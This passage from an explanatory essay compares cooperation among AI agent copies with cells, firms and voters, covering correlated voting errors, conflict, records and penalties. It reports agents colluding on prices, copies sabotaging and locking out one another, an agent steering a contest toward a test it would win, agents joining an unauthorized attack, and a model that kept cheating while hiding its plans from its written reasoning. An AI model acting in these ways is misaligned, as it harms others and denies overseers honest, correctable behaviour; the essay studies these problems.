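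This is an analogy, since nothing in the training reproduces, and it is incomplete. If each copy earns its own score, training can still teach all the copies to take points from their teammates, because doing so raises the score of whichever copy does it. The reward therefore matters as well as the shared network. A group reward favours anything that raises the group's score, so it would teach the shopkeeping agents to fix prices even faster.

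### What carries over from cells, firms and voters

| Mechanism | In organisms, firms or societies | Among AI agents | Support for the claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining votes | Works best when members err separately | Copies often err together | Evidence that they act alike, and arithmetic for the effect |
| Merging goals | Bargains and contracts | Some agents settle conflicts by agreement | Evidence from one set of experiments |
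| Pooling information | Dances, prices, meetings | Shared libraries spread discoveries and cheats alike | Evidence |
| Dividing work | Organs and departments | Helps with separable tasks, but can drop constraints | Evidence |
| Shared fate | Cells reproduce only through the body | Copies have no common fate unless somebody creates one | Evidence of conflict, and an analogy with clones |
| Rewarding contribution | Piece rates and profit shares | Replays can measure each agent's effect | Evidence from small tests |
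| Policing | Egg-eating, auditors, courts | Records make detection cheaper, but penalties are mostly missing | Evidence on detection, analogy on penalties |
| A common goal | Culture and routines | Written instructions, or a group reward in training | Evidence for games, analogy for selection |

Copies of one model add less to a vote than their number suggests. Suppose several agents estimate next year's bicycle sales, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates is then as accurate as the average of

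n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.3, ten agents are worth 2.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 3.3, and no number of agents is worth more than 3.4. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real figure will vary with the task. Agents that can see one another's answers may also follow the majority, which makes matters worse. Mixing models from different developers would help if they make different mistakes.

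Being alike also has some advantages. Two copies of a model should find it easy to make the same choice without talking, as the shopkeepers did with their prices. They have more trouble when they need to choose differently, as in Riedl's guessing game.

#### Copies that fought each other

Copies of one AI model can work against each other, even though the cells of a body, which are also genetic copies, usually cooperate. Anthropic put three copies of one model on a shared computer system and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others. The agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting out the rest or didn't end.

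Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after one of them had won by force. In several runs they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave way. This was peaceful, but it left two of the three sets of instructions unfulfilled. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that it would probably win, much as Ngo's bargaining subagents might.

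But the cells of a body share a fate as well as genes. An AI agent gets most of its immediate goals from its instructions, and the outcome of one task hardly affects whether the developer keeps using the model. Three copies of a model with conflicting instructions are therefore more like identical triplets working for rival firms than like cells in a body. Even without a conflict, agents may not help one another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies language models that fail to collaborate even when they would lose nothing by helping.

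#### Reading the records

AI agents mostly communicate in writing, so whoever runs them can keep every message. A firm investigating a fraud has to rely on people's memories, whereas the DeepMind researchers could sort all 100 agents by what they had done. Waites sees these records as a reason to study organizations with AI agents. But someone still has to read them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an unauthorized attack on another company. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

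Penalties are harder than detection to carry over from human groups to AI agents. A farmer in Valencia who takes too much water loses money and his neighbours' good opinion. Anthropic points out that its agents have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who will remember what they did. A developer can instead cut off an agent's access, or penalize misconduct in training so that later versions misbehave less.

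Penalties in training can also make the records of a model's reasoning unreliable. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting, and penalized it whenever the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its plans to do so.
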